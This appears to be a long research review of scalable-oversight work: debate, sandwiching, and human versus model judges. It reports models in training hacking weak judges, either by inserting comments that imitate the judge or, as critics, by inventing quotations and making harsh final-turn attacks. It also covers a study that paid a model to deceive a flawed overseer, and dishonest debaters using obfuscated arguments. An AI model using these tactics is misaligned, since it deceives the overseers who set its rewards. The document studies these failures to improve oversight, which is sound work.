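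Later researchers copied the idea behind PRM800K more than they extended its data. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), this kind of human labeling gives good annotations but is expensive, slow and hard to expand. A common alternative is to have a model finish a solution many times from a given step and count the step as good if most attempts reach the right answer. This can label far more steps than people could, but it requires knowing the right answer.

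*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) describes a method that uses no human labelers. It relies on a mixture-of-experts model, in which a routing component chooses which parts of the model process each piece of text. The method scores each reasoning step by the confidence of that routing, and a separate reward model learns to predict the scores. When another model makes a mistake, the reward model identifies the weakest step and the other model tries again from there.

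These methods may be good ways to improve a model's mathematics, but they drop the part of PRM800K most relevant to oversight. If people can judge each step of an argument, they may be able to supervise work whose final answer nobody knows. Counting successful attempts doesn't help there, and routing confidence reflects what a model has computed but gives supervisors no way to check it. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that training directly on such scores, whether people or software supplied the labels, also risks reward hacking, which Google DeepMind's 2026 debate study tried to prevent.

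A lab that keeps paying its trained contractors can also have them work with new models, which a fixed dataset doesn't allow. During the CriticGPT project, the researchers twice gave contractors a newer critic to try to fool, so the bugs they planted became harder to catch as the critics improved. PRM800K contains labels only for solutions that OpenAI's models wrote at the time.

Labelers kept on from one project may lack the skills for the next. The labelers OpenAI kept from 2020 to 2021 could move from short posts to books because both jobs involved comparing summaries. The CriticGPT reviewers needed to know Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per piece of code. Even if OpenAI had kept all of its 2020 labelers, it would still have had to recruit programmers for that work.

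## Why did most later experiments replace human judges with models?

OpenAI kept paying trained contractors because it needed them for ChatGPT. Debate experiments didn't support a product, and after 2023 most researchers who ran them stopped using human judges. Model judges were cheaper and gave results in hours instead of weeks. Once researchers began training models on the outcomes of debates, using human judges became impractical, because one training run can require tens of thousands of verdicts. There is little evidence that model judges behave like human ones, considering how many experiments rely on them.

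### A weaker model in the non-expert's place

A 2022 forum post proposed replacing the non-experts in sandwiching experiments with weaker language models, and called this "artificial sandwiching". Its author was setting up sandwiching experiments with people and found them slow to run. Researchers have to design a way for non-experts to use a model, then pilot it, often many times. Each participant spends at least tens of minutes on a question, and the researchers need enough answers for a reliable average. Setting up an experiment large enough to give a clear result usually took several weeks. Several people had asked the author whether a weaker model could be used instead, and in individual cases the author often had no decisive reason to refuse.

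Several weeks may even have been optimistic, since Michael and colleagues' study took nearly a year.

The post went through the roles in a sandwiching experiment and changed as few of them as possible:

| Role | Standard sandwiching | Artificial sandwiching |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | A person who cannot do the task alone | A language model that is too weak, or that researchers have restricted so that it cannot do the task alone |
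| Assistant | A stronger model that does not reliably give its best answer | The same, but researchers may have to make it mislead |
| Expert | A skilled person, or an answer key | An answer key |

In one of the post's examples, two capable models debate an exam question from MMLU and a small model judges. One debater has to defend a wrong answer. The researchers can change the rules of the debate and see, within hours, whether the small model gets more questions right. In another, a model that can read only short texts asks another model, which can read long ones, about a long document.

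The author saw a problem with the assistant's role when a model replaces the human judge. A person and a model may have different goals, but two versions of the same model probably share theirs. If they differ only in ability, the weaker one should ask the stronger one for the answer and accept it, so the experiment doesn't test oversight. Debate avoids this problem because its rules require one side to mislead the judge. Other procedures don't avoid it, so replacing human judges with models favored research on debate and similar contests.

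The post also listed two drawbacks for researchers, who would get no practice in the logistics of working with people and no experience of the conflicts that arise between people and models. Such practice was a large part of what Cotra had hoped an early start would provide. One commenter thought the loss was more fundamental. They found sandwiching interesting because a person has to convey what they want to a model that is better at the task, and a debate over two fixed answers skips that step. The author replied that the purpose was to try out techniques quickly and then adapt them for people, and still planned to prioritize experiments with people.

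### Model judges at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The researchers at New York University and Anthropic who worked on debate also had human judges in mind. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described their main agenda as "human-moderated AI-AI debate". Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiments at Anthropic, which used models in every role, were a preliminary test of whether models like Claude 2 were good enough for this research.

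Two copies of a Claude 2 model each wrote one argument for an answer to a QuALITY question. Another Claude 2 model, which could not see the story, chose between them. The debaters did not see each other's arguments, because in Anthropic's earlier attempts the models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds.

Radhakrishnan trained the debater on 1,586 questions and, at the same time, trained the judge to pick the right answers. An argument's reward was the margin by which the judge favored its answer, so the losing argument got a negative reward. On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A "blind" judge, which had the same training but saw only the questions and answers, stayed at about 67%.

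It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better debating. The judge had been trained on the correct answers, and its accuracy did not clearly increase with the strength of the debaters. The blind judge's 67% is also well above guessing, so either some wrong answers were easy to spot or the model had memorized some of the stories. Arnesen and colleagues later cited this project as an example of training that had not significantly improved judge accuracy. Radhakrishnan thought the results promising enough to continue, and listed experiments with human judges among the next steps.

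Kenton and colleagues said they used model judges in their 2024 study because models cost less and allowed faster iteration. They tested six procedures on nine tasks, with 128 questions per task and four judge models, which took about 5 million model calls. Khan and colleagues, by comparison, had collected 6,476 human judgments.

This scale let Kenton and colleagues test a version of debate that earlier teams had not. As well as assigning answers, they let the stronger model choose which one to defend, as it would in real use, and measured how often the judge agreed. A single adviser was equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so training a model on such verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. When an opponent argued against the model's choice, judges accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

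Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks when the researchers assigned the answers to argue for. But Kenton and colleagues called consultancy a weak baseline, because the consultant is wrong half the time by design. They also doubted that their model judges were well suited to the role, because models are mostly trained and tested on answering questions and may be unfamiliar with judging debates. They suggested training models to judge debates and running studies with human judges for comparison.

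In another line of research, weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, without any debate, and see how far it can exceed its supervisor. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Burns and colleagues (2023) showed that this weak supervision can bring out a strong model's capabilities. That finding supports the general idea of a weak overseer, but it doesn't show whether a weak model makes the same mistakes as a person.

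### An overseer written in code

A 2025 project used a short computer program as the overseer. This let the researchers control its mistakes completely, which they could not have done with a person or a language model.

The task came from the party game Codenames. One player sees six good words and four bad ones, and gives a one-word clue meant to point only to the good words. In this version, the second player was a fixed program that guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped when it hit a bad one. The score was the number of good words it guessed. The researchers trained a small language model (7 billion parameters) to give the clues. Its reward came from an overseer that predicted the score by comparing words, and the researchers gave this overseer particular flaws. A negligent overseer, for instance, ignored some of the bad words.

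They tried two ways of helping the overseer. In consultancy, the model named the good words it was aiming at, so the overseer had to check only those. With critiques, a second model claimed that a particular bad word would come up before one of the targets, and the overseer had to check only such claims. Both also reduced the number of comparisons a flawless overseer made per clue, from about nine to 4.5 with consultancy and 2.3 with critiques.

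The researchers also paid the model for cheating. Its reward was

R = Rₒ + α(Rₒ − Rᵣ)

where Rₒ is the flawed overseer's score, Rᵣ is the score that a flawless overseer would give, and α is the strength of the incentive to deceive. Suppose that α is 0.5. A clue that both overseers score at 3 earns 3, but a clue that the flawed overseer scores at 3 and the flawless one at 2 earns 3.5. A procedure that gives good results even under this incentive is less likely to have succeeded through luck or because the model never tried to exploit it.

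When the overseer had no help and ignored one of the four bad words, an α of 0.375 lowered the model's true score by about 0.65 but the overseer's score by only about 0.05. Under consultancy, a similar effect required an α of 0.75 and an overseer that ignored two bad words, and the true score then fell by about 0.3.

Some of the project's findings follow from how the researchers wrote the program. Each kind of help either removed a flaw completely or had no effect on it, and the researchers knew in advance which would happen. Neither kind could correct an overseer that misjudged how similar two words were. The researchers concluded that AI assistance can make up for what people fail to consider, but probably cannot correct a bias in their final judgment. They called for studies of how people are biased in such judgments, which cannot be done with a simulated overseer.

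### Why training a model needs a model judge

Between 2022 and 2024, most debate experiments tested models without training them further. The original purpose of debate was to train models, using the judge's verdicts as rewards, which requires far more verdicts than testing does.

Model judges can be much cheaper and faster than human ones. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja et al., 2026) estimates the cost of a training run at about $250. Each run had about 100 steps of 512 debates, so it needed over 51,000 verdicts. Khan and colleagues' human judges made roughly 6.5 judgments an hour and earned $35 an hour. At that rate, people would need almost 8,000 hours to judge one run and would earn over $270,000. Training would also take longer, since each step would have to wait for about 80 hours of judging.

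Researchers can collect human labels beforehand, as OpenAI did for its summarizer, and train a model to predict them. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that this delays training too, and that as the main model changes, more of the labels describe outputs it no longer produces.

### What happened when a weak judge set the rewards

Google DeepMind's study of August 2026, by Kenton and colleagues, is the most encouraging result so far for training with debate. The model in training was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers froze the judge, meaning that it learned nothing during the experiment. A training step worked like this:

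1. The model writes a solution to a mathematics problem.
2. The same model, with different instructions, writes a critique of the solution.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solution's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critique's reward is the rest. If six of the eight votes favor the solution, it gets 0.75 and the critique gets 0.25.
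5. The model learns from both rewards, so it improves as a solver and as a critic.

In the comparison run, the judge voted on the solution without a critic, and the model learned to exploit the judge. Rewards rose while accuracy fell. The model added comments to its solutions that were written to look like the judge's. These comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

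With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept matching the correct answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was similar, at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. A third run, in which a program checked the final answers and set the rewards, reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the unaided judge and verified answers (2.1 of 4.7 points).

That percentage makes a two-point gain sound large. Kenton and colleagues argued convincingly that the stability mattered more, because when nobody knows the right answers, researchers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training in time.

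The result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, critiques became very long and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward longer text. The researchers then penalized critiques over a limit, trying 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150, the critic began to use bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, though accuracy held steady. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge during training unless researchers restrict them. But the word limit also prevents a critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

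They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Giving the solver a turn to reply helped restore the judge's accuracy, and the final results nearly matched those of the stronger judge with one critique.

### Where exploitation grew worse

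Wells and colleagues used a similar design and got a less reassuring result. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On new competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose during training and ended between the results of a run without a critic and a run with verified answers. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

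The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms. In the longer debates it also learned to agree with the solver at first and then attack in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, deteriorated in the same way but more slowly.

The solver kept improving while the judge got worse, probably because training compared each solution's reward with those of seven other attempts at the same problem. A better attempt could still earn a higher reward than the others even if the judge rejected most of them.

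Kenton and colleagues suggest that one reason the studies differed is that the model in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already solve most of its problems. Wells and colleagues seem to have limited the length of the model's reasoning to make room for improvement. Critique length may also have contributed. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times the longest critique in Google DeepMind's main experiments, and their critic appears to have behaved much like Google DeepMind's did before the word limit was introduced.

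Wells and colleagues cautioned that their main comparison came from a single run of each version and that they had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic. They also suggested fixes, such as penalizing a critic whose objection the solver can show to be false, but were unsure whether fixing one failure would expose another.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) measured whether debate would give accurate rewards for training, but did not train a model on them. For the three pairs of models that benefited, the critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed the rate at which they rejected right ones. This is useful for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards a model for bad reasoning, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Removing the later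 rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A June update with a mathematics task, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), reported that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

Studies differ on whether the critic has to learn. Google DeepMind's early runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with no critic. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, however, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that improving the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. They imitated training by generating many answers and keeping the best, so the two results may not be comparable. Both groups agree that extra rounds of debate make a judge harder to exploit.

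All of these judges were language models, and their weaknesses were the main obstacles in the training studies. Google DeepMind's word limit corrects for one model's bias toward long text. Nobody has shown that people would need the same limit, or that they would be fooled by a solution that pretends to be the judge.

### Do human and model judges respond alike?

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, both human and model judges did better after debates than after consultancies, although people were more accurate throughout. That suggests a model judge can help researchers choose between procedures, even if they can learn little from it about how accurate people would be. However, the human and model judges were at the same disadvantage, because neither had read the story.

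Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges on their 100 items about little-known technologies, where nothing was hidden. Each item pairs a true statement with a false one. In a typical pair about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, one statement says the government banned them and the other says it only supported exploratory research. The human judges were recruited online through Prolific, and each judged only one case.

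Each judge first chose a statement and gave a confidence score. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements over three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn, and the judge chose again. In the consultancy version, one copy argued for one statement and the judge could ask it questions. Other groups answered a related question after the debate, or discussed the debate with other people or with models.

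Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). Accuracy stayed about the same with consultancy, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The table shows the results for five commercial models that judged the same debates. In one condition, the models started from what they knew. In the other, the researchers instructed them to hold a general belief about the topic, which was true for half of them and false for the rest.

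| Judge | Own knowledge: before and after debate | Assigned belief: before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |

Only three of the changes were statistically significant: GPT-5.2's gain with its own knowledge, and the gains of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with assigned beliefs. Three small open models also judged the debates, and none improved significantly in any condition. One of them, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% when using its own knowledge.

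These results show that a model's response to a debate may be a poor guide to a person's. They don't show that people are better judges, since models with their own knowledge finished well ahead of people. Carro and colleagues suspect that the models had little to gain because they already knew most of the facts, whereas debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Telling a model to hold a false belief doesn't remove that knowledge. The instructions may also have seemed contradictory, since they told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the arguments were good enough.

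The human result is less solid than it looks. The 507 human decisions cover all five versions of the experiment, and the percentages for debate fit a group of only 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. With a group that size, a score of 57.6% is consistent with a true accuracy of about 47% to 68%, so it is not clearly better than guessing. This group also started about seven points below the average for all the human judges, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean. Its final lead of nine points over the consultancy group could also be due to chance.

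Carro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They wrote the statements without having experts in the fields check them. The questions were unfamiliar but simple, and did not require the long chains of reasoning that make real work hard to supervise. The strongest model judges were also close in ability to the debaters.

Carro and colleagues also describe a contrasting experiment, in which Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people and models judge debates about COVID-19 and climate change. Models that played a person with particular beliefs were more accurate than both the human judges and the models without such a role. Debate also helped people less than it did in Carro and colleagues' own experiment. The two experiments used similar methods but gave different results on how well a model can imitate a person's judgment, so the choice of topic may matter as much as the kind of judge.

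Groups of human judges also behaved differently from groups of models. When Carro and colleagues combined human verdicts and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy after debate was 65.3%, the highest they measured for people. Voting did not reliably improve the accuracy of panels of three or seven models, and seven models did no better than three. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When copies discussed a debate, those in a correct minority abandoned their view more often than those in a wrong minority corrected theirs. Panels that mixed different models did not have this problem. People can make up for one another's mistakes because they make different ones, which can't be relied on with copies of one model.

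### What people no longer had to do, and what only they can show

A team that uses model judges does not have to recruit, screen, train or pay people. It also does not need a judging website, weeks of practice or a scoring rule that encourages judges to report their confidence honestly. The 2022 and 2023 teams had spent much of their effort on these things, but most later debate studies did not need them. Those studies kept the consultancy baseline and much of the debate format, neither of which depends on who is judging.

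The aim in the 2022 post was to try out ideas on models and then return to people, but the second step rarely happened. Radhakrishnan recommended human experiments in 2023, as did Kenton and colleagues in 2024, yet Google DeepMind's next study again used a model judge, which training made almost unavoidable.

Some researchers also argue that human judges are less necessary than they seemed. Kenton and colleagues point out that AI companies may well use each generation of models to judge the next. In that case, an experiment with a weaker model as judge would be a small version of what the companies would be doing. Wells and colleagues expect that labs may even want their most capable models as judges, since the newest models seem no less aligned than older ones.

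Both versions of the argument still depend on people at some point. Wells and colleagues note that developers could be confident in such a judge only on tasks where people can reliably settle the basic claims that a debate reduces to, so that the judge can learn to be at least as good as they are. Experiments with Flash Lite or Llama cannot show how far people can settle those claims reliably, which arguments mislead people in particular, or whether people without an answer key will notice that a model has learned to mislead them.

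Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and the model in training had similar designs and training data, so they may share blind spots and habits of reasoning, while a person overseeing a much more capable system might fail in quite different ways. Google DeepMind needed a length limit because its judge overrated long critiques, whereas Carro and colleagues set a 100-word limit in their debates so that human judges would keep paying attention.

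## Where did the researchers take what they had learned?

Once models took over as judges, debate research had less need for people who knew how to run experiments with human judges. Some of those researchers went on to test AI models, advise governments or train newcomers. Author lists record only where people worked when a paper came out, so careers are easiest to trace for researchers who have also talked or written about their own, especially Geoffrey Irving and Beth Barnes. In 2019, two years before Cotra's post, both were at OpenAI studying debates between people.

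### The 2019 call for social scientists

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, began with the plan to align AI systems by asking people many questions about what they want. People answer such questions unreliably because they have biases, lack knowledge and can only think for so long. Only psychology experiments can settle how much this unreliability matters and which ways of asking reduce it. Most safety researchers had trained in machine learning and did not know how to run such experiments.

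Because language models could not yet hold a real debate, Irving and Askell proposed that people play the two debaters and the judge. The experiment would need no machine learning, so psychologists could start immediately. The New York University group later did much the same with its student debaters.

Irving and Askell worried mainly about the judge. They thought of debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow an argument they could never have come up with, and so reach better answers, but a judge who likes having their prejudices confirmed would reward debaters for confirming them. Irving and Askell guessed that debate would work only for judges above some threshold of ability, and they did not know whether people were above it. Elasky and colleagues reported a threshold of this kind in June 2026, but for model judges.

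The hope was to find or train "superjudges". The model was the Good Judgment Project, in which Philip Tetlock showed that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and that brief training improved people's forecasts even a year or two later. The essay listed seven questions about judges for social scientists to answer. Later studies addressed some of them, usually as a by-product of other work.

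| Question in 2019 | What later human studies did |
|---|---|
| How well do untrained people judge? | Carro and colleagues tested members of the public, who improved from 41% to 58% |
| Can researchers pick out good judges without an answer key? | Khan and colleagues screened by agreement, which gave nearly the same ranking as accuracy |
| Does judging skill carry over between subjects? | The two largest studies of hidden-passage debate used only stories |
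| Does training help? | Two teams trained judges, but without an untrained group for comparison |
| Which kinds of question do people answer best? | Little, since most studies drew on one kind of question |
| Do restrictions on debaters make judging easier? | Teams used word limits and verified quotations, and tested some of the variations |
| Do groups judge better than individuals? | Pooling verdicts raised accuracy in both studies that tried it |

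The third question may be the most important. Irving and Askell argued that if skill in one subject does not transfer to another, there is little reason to trust judges on questions that nobody can check.

They also gave their own argument for starting early. They expected methods for training AI to change but results about people to partly carry over, writing that "The algorithms may change; humans will not." They expected comparisons between two forms of debate to hold up better than claims that either one works. They thought a failure would be useful too, because it would leave more time to try something else. They did not foresee that researchers would take humans, the part they had expected to last, out of the experiment.

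They thought aligning a very advanced system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions. The largest debate study with human judges, by Khan and colleagues, used 21 people.

### How many social scientists did the field hire?

When they announced the essay, Irving and Askell said that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists to work on it. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many social scientists the field hired. The closest figure comes from a July 2022 forum post by a computational cognitive scientist who had run experiments with thousands of participants and so was close to the ideal candidate. The post estimated that there were zero to two openings a year, which would make about seven at most between the essay and the post.

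The post also suggests that employers wanted technical skills. DeepMind was hiring one person to help with human experiments, and an applicant said the early stages covered neural networks, coding and algorithms but included no questions about research on human subjects. The author thought readers had taken the essay's title too broadly, because the jobs suited only a few quantitative researchers who could program. The author thought most other social scientists would do better in governance, operations or building up the field.

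People with a background in machine learning ran most of the human studies, and they had to learn some things twice. Irving and Askell's essay describes an informal debate at OpenAI about whether two classes of computational problem, PP and BPP, are probably equal. A layperson who was in the room but said little believed the lying debater because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge who saw it identified the honest side.

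In autumn 2022 the New York University group also began its pilots with silent judges, ran into the same problem and made the same change. The group repeated the mistake even though it knew the earlier work. Bowman credited Irving, Askell and Barnes for their ideas in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*.

The essay's criteria for a good task had more visible success. It asked for known answers, plausible wrong ones, debaters who know more than the judge, an argument too long to write out in full and some facts the judge can check. It also warned that liars may give themselves away by taking longer to reply. Michael and colleagues met all of these criteria, and they dealt with the timing problem by holding back each speech until both were ready. They missed only the two criteria that the essay marked as optional or ideal, which were testing particular biases and using realistic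 tasks.

### Beth Barnes and METR

Before joining OpenAI, Barnes was research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, according to her interviewer Filan (2021). Irving told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that he had hired her. She then worked with Irving, Paul Christiano and Long Ouyang on a team called Reflection-Humans. In the second half of 2019 the team looked for ways for evaluators to get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, described this work as following from the call for research on the human side of AI safety, so at least one team took up Irving and Askell's program directly.

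In Irving's account, people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes would find a way for the dishonest debater to win, change the rules to prevent it and run more debates. This went quickly until the team found a problem it could not fix. A dishonest debater could make a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only object that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one would answer that anyone who knew of an error should be able to point to it.

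Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. They discovered the problem by watching people try to win, and nobody had derived it on paper beforehand. Irving said in 2026 that there was still no good solution, and that the problem could affect any method in which models help to supervise stronger models.

Barnes later founded METR, which designs and runs evaluations of AI models. Filan (2024), in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, introduced her as its co-founder and head of research, and she is now its chief executive. METR is best known for measuring the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. This requires human baselines, which means finding people with the right skills, giving them the task under suitable conditions and timing them.

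Running a debate study takes some of the same skills. In both cases the experimenter has to recruit suitable people, motivate them, and work out whether a poor result reflects the task or the person. The 2019 essay warned that a debate experiment would mislead if the debaters played badly, for instance because they had little practice at lying. Filan's 2024 interview addressed the parallel question of whether models show their full capabilities in evaluations.

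Her career offers other explanations for that resemblance, though. Her biography on METR's website says that she worked at DeepMind on scaling laws for forecasting progress in deep learning, which is closer than debate to charting what models can do over time. It also says that at OpenAI she checked code models for misalignment before release, which is close to METR's work. The debate experiments are one of several things that could have prepared her, so METR's human baselines are only a possible descendant of them.

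The link from Reflection-Humans to OpenAI's labeling work is more direct. Christiano led the team that trained the 2020 summarizer, and Ouyang co-wrote the papers on that summarizer, book summarization and InstructGPT. All three projects depended on reliable judgments from non-experts. The direction of influence is uncertain because OpenAI had already learned about managing labelers from its failed 2019 project, and the teams worked at the same company at about the same time.

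### Irving's return to theory

Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He left DeepMind in December 2023. In April 2024 he started at the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, where he was a research director and later chief scientist.

His own account of the job, *Reflections on AISI*, contains little about human judges. At the start he spent about 80% of his technical advising on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end he spent 80% of it across most of the institute's research teams, on subjects ranging from statistics to getting models to show their full abilities in evaluations. In 2023 he believed he was giving up technical research to advise on policy, but he later called this "a bad take" because independent groups had much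 more room to do research than he had thought.

In August 2025 Irving posted a list of research areas in cognitive science for the institute's Alignment Project. Six years after the 2019 essay, he still thought there was work on its subject for people who study the mind, though the list was far less than a program of experiments.

In 2026 he left for family reasons and moved back to the San Francisco Bay Area. Researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a startup working on alignment theory, formed a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Two weeks after the launch, it changed its name to Resolution because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

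Resolution's initial areas are learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Irving told Reed that it would rely heavily on theory and automation. Proofs can be checked, which makes it easier to train models on theory and use them for it. At the UK institute, Irving's colleagues had tried to build up a field of researchers, and he described the new plan as a pivot toward automation.

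This almost reverses the 2019 plan, when Irving wanted people to stand in for machines that were not good enough. By his own account, one of his reasons for using people still holds. He told Reed that when models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays within a few turns, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours and make dozens or hundreds of points. If so, human debaters can still show how long debates go wrong, and current models cannot. Irving instead proposes to describe such debates mathematically. Obfuscated arguments are among the obstacles he wants to study this way, so the human experiments gave him a problem to work on, though he no longer uses that method.

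### The New York University group and its collaborators

Samuel Bowman moved into industry while the human studies were still going on. He led Anthropic's 2022 sandwiching study, was listed under both New York University and Anthropic on Michael and colleagues' 2023 paper, and under Anthropic alone on Khan and colleagues' 2024 paper. He is also the main link between the group's projects. Alicia Parrish, who helped lead QuALITY and ran the 2022 debate experiments, is not an author of the 2023 study.

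The group's skill at writing and checking questions carried over most clearly to GPQA, which separates experts from skilled non-experts much as QuALITY's hard subset separated patient readers from hurried ones. GPQA's first author, David Rein, was listed under both New York University and the AI company Cohere in 2023, and later worked on the 2024 debate-training study with Julian Michael and Samuel Arnesen.

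Michael's experience with human judges was unusually hands-on. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he said the group had hired half of the university's debate team. He later mentored the word-game project that used a short computer program as its overseer. That project began in MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced ones. He could teach his students a good deal about designing incentives and baselines, but they had no judges to recruit or train.

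MATS had also supplied people for human studies. John Hughes and Dan Valentine, two of the three lead authors on Khan and colleagues' paper, listed MATS as an affiliation. The third, Akbir Khan, was at University College London, and other co-authors worked at Anthropic, Redwood Research and FAR AI. Radhakrishnan thanked Khan, Hughes, Valentine, Michael, Rein, Irving and Askell in an update from Anthropic. A newcomer to this group could ask the people who had made the earlier mistakes, which is probably a faster way to learn than reading appendices.

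### Ought and Modulo Research

Ought, a nonprofit, ran experiments on what it called factored cognition. Teams of people broke a hard question into easier ones, answered those and combined the answers, imitating a training method called iterated amplification. Irving and Askell cited the project in 2019 as an example of the research they wanted. Ought later moved from these experiments to building Elicit, an AI tool for research.

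Dividing a task into small steps is useful whether people or models do the work, so this idea could carry over from human workers to models. OpenAI's book-summarization project divided its task in a similar way, with models doing most of the work. Knowing how to coordinate a team of human workers was less likely to carry over.

Gabriel Recchia's organization, Modulo Research, still depends on people with expert knowledge. For FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues had experts mark errors and judge which items were clear enough to use. The experts kept only 222 of the 319 medical solutions and 120 of the 192 sets of answers about Lojban, but 382 of the 396 GPQA-based items. Experts had already checked the GPQA questions when that dataset was made, which may partly explain the difference. The choice of medical questions may also have contributed, since they were selected because models got them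 wrong, and models are more likely to get faulty questions wrong.

They ran their tests on Inspect, evaluation software from the UK institute. In this case oversight research benefited from a tool built for testing models, whereas the early-start argument was that benefits would flow the other way.

### Did the skills spread, or were these able people?

If the early studies taught something that was hard to learn elsewhere, later teams in contact with the early researchers should have avoided their mistakes. The evidence is mixed. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds after reading that judges in 2023 had stopped too soon, and GPQA used the QuALITY team's way of checking questions. But the New York University pilots repeated a mistake that OpenAI had reported more than three years earlier.

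Much of the rest is standard practice in experimental psychology, such as running pilots, paying for accuracy, screening participants, and hiding cues that give the answer away. Irving and Askell argued that social scientists already knew these things, so an evaluation team could have hired one instead of a veteran of debate experiments and been no worse off. The same goes for human-uplift studies, which measure how much a model's help improves people's work. Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment likewise compared people with and without an assistant, but medical researchers had been comparing treated and untreated groups for generations.

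The careers of Barnes and Irving suggest that people like them would probably have become competent evaluators without the early debate work, which weakens the argument for starting early. Barnes had worked on forecasting AI progress before she ran a debate, and Irving's duties at the UK institute were too broad for experience with human subjects to have been his main qualification. They would have been less likely to find obfuscated arguments as early without that work, because finding them took repeated rounds of people trying to cheat a judge, and in 2019 no model could have taken those people's place.

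## Would later research have been worse off without the early work?

Without the early experiments, researchers would probably have found obfuscated arguments later than they did. Most of the early investments were in more ordinary infrastructure: question sets, judging procedures, websites and arrangements with raters. Later research needed one of these only if researchers used it, it saved them time, and nobody else would have supplied something similar by then. Reuse is the easiest condition to document, but it is the weakest evidence of need. A team may reuse a dataset that it could have replaced in a week, or save months with a tool that a company would soon have sold it.

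### What an early start has to earn

A simple formula combines the three claims:

net gain = (s × n × w) − c

Here s is the number of weeks a tool saves each later study, and n is the number of later studies that use the tool and could not have got something as good elsewhere. The value of a later week, measured in early weeks, is w, and c is the number of weeks spent building the tool.

Suppose a team spends 26 weeks building a judging platform, and three later studies each save 4 weeks by using it. These figures are invented. The later studies save 12 weeks between them, so if all weeks are worth the same, the team has lost 14. The platform pays off only if a later week is worth more than about 2.2 early ones (26 ÷ 12). Small changes to the story move that threshold a long way:

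| Invented case | Weeks saved later | Weeks spent early | A later week must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three studies use the platform | 12 | 26 | 2.2 early weeks |
| A similar platform appears elsewhere before the third study | 8 | 26 | 3.3 early weeks |
| Ten studies use the platform | 40 | 26 | 0.65 early weeks |
| Half the building time went into an experiment worth running anyway | 12 | 13 | 1.1 early weeks |

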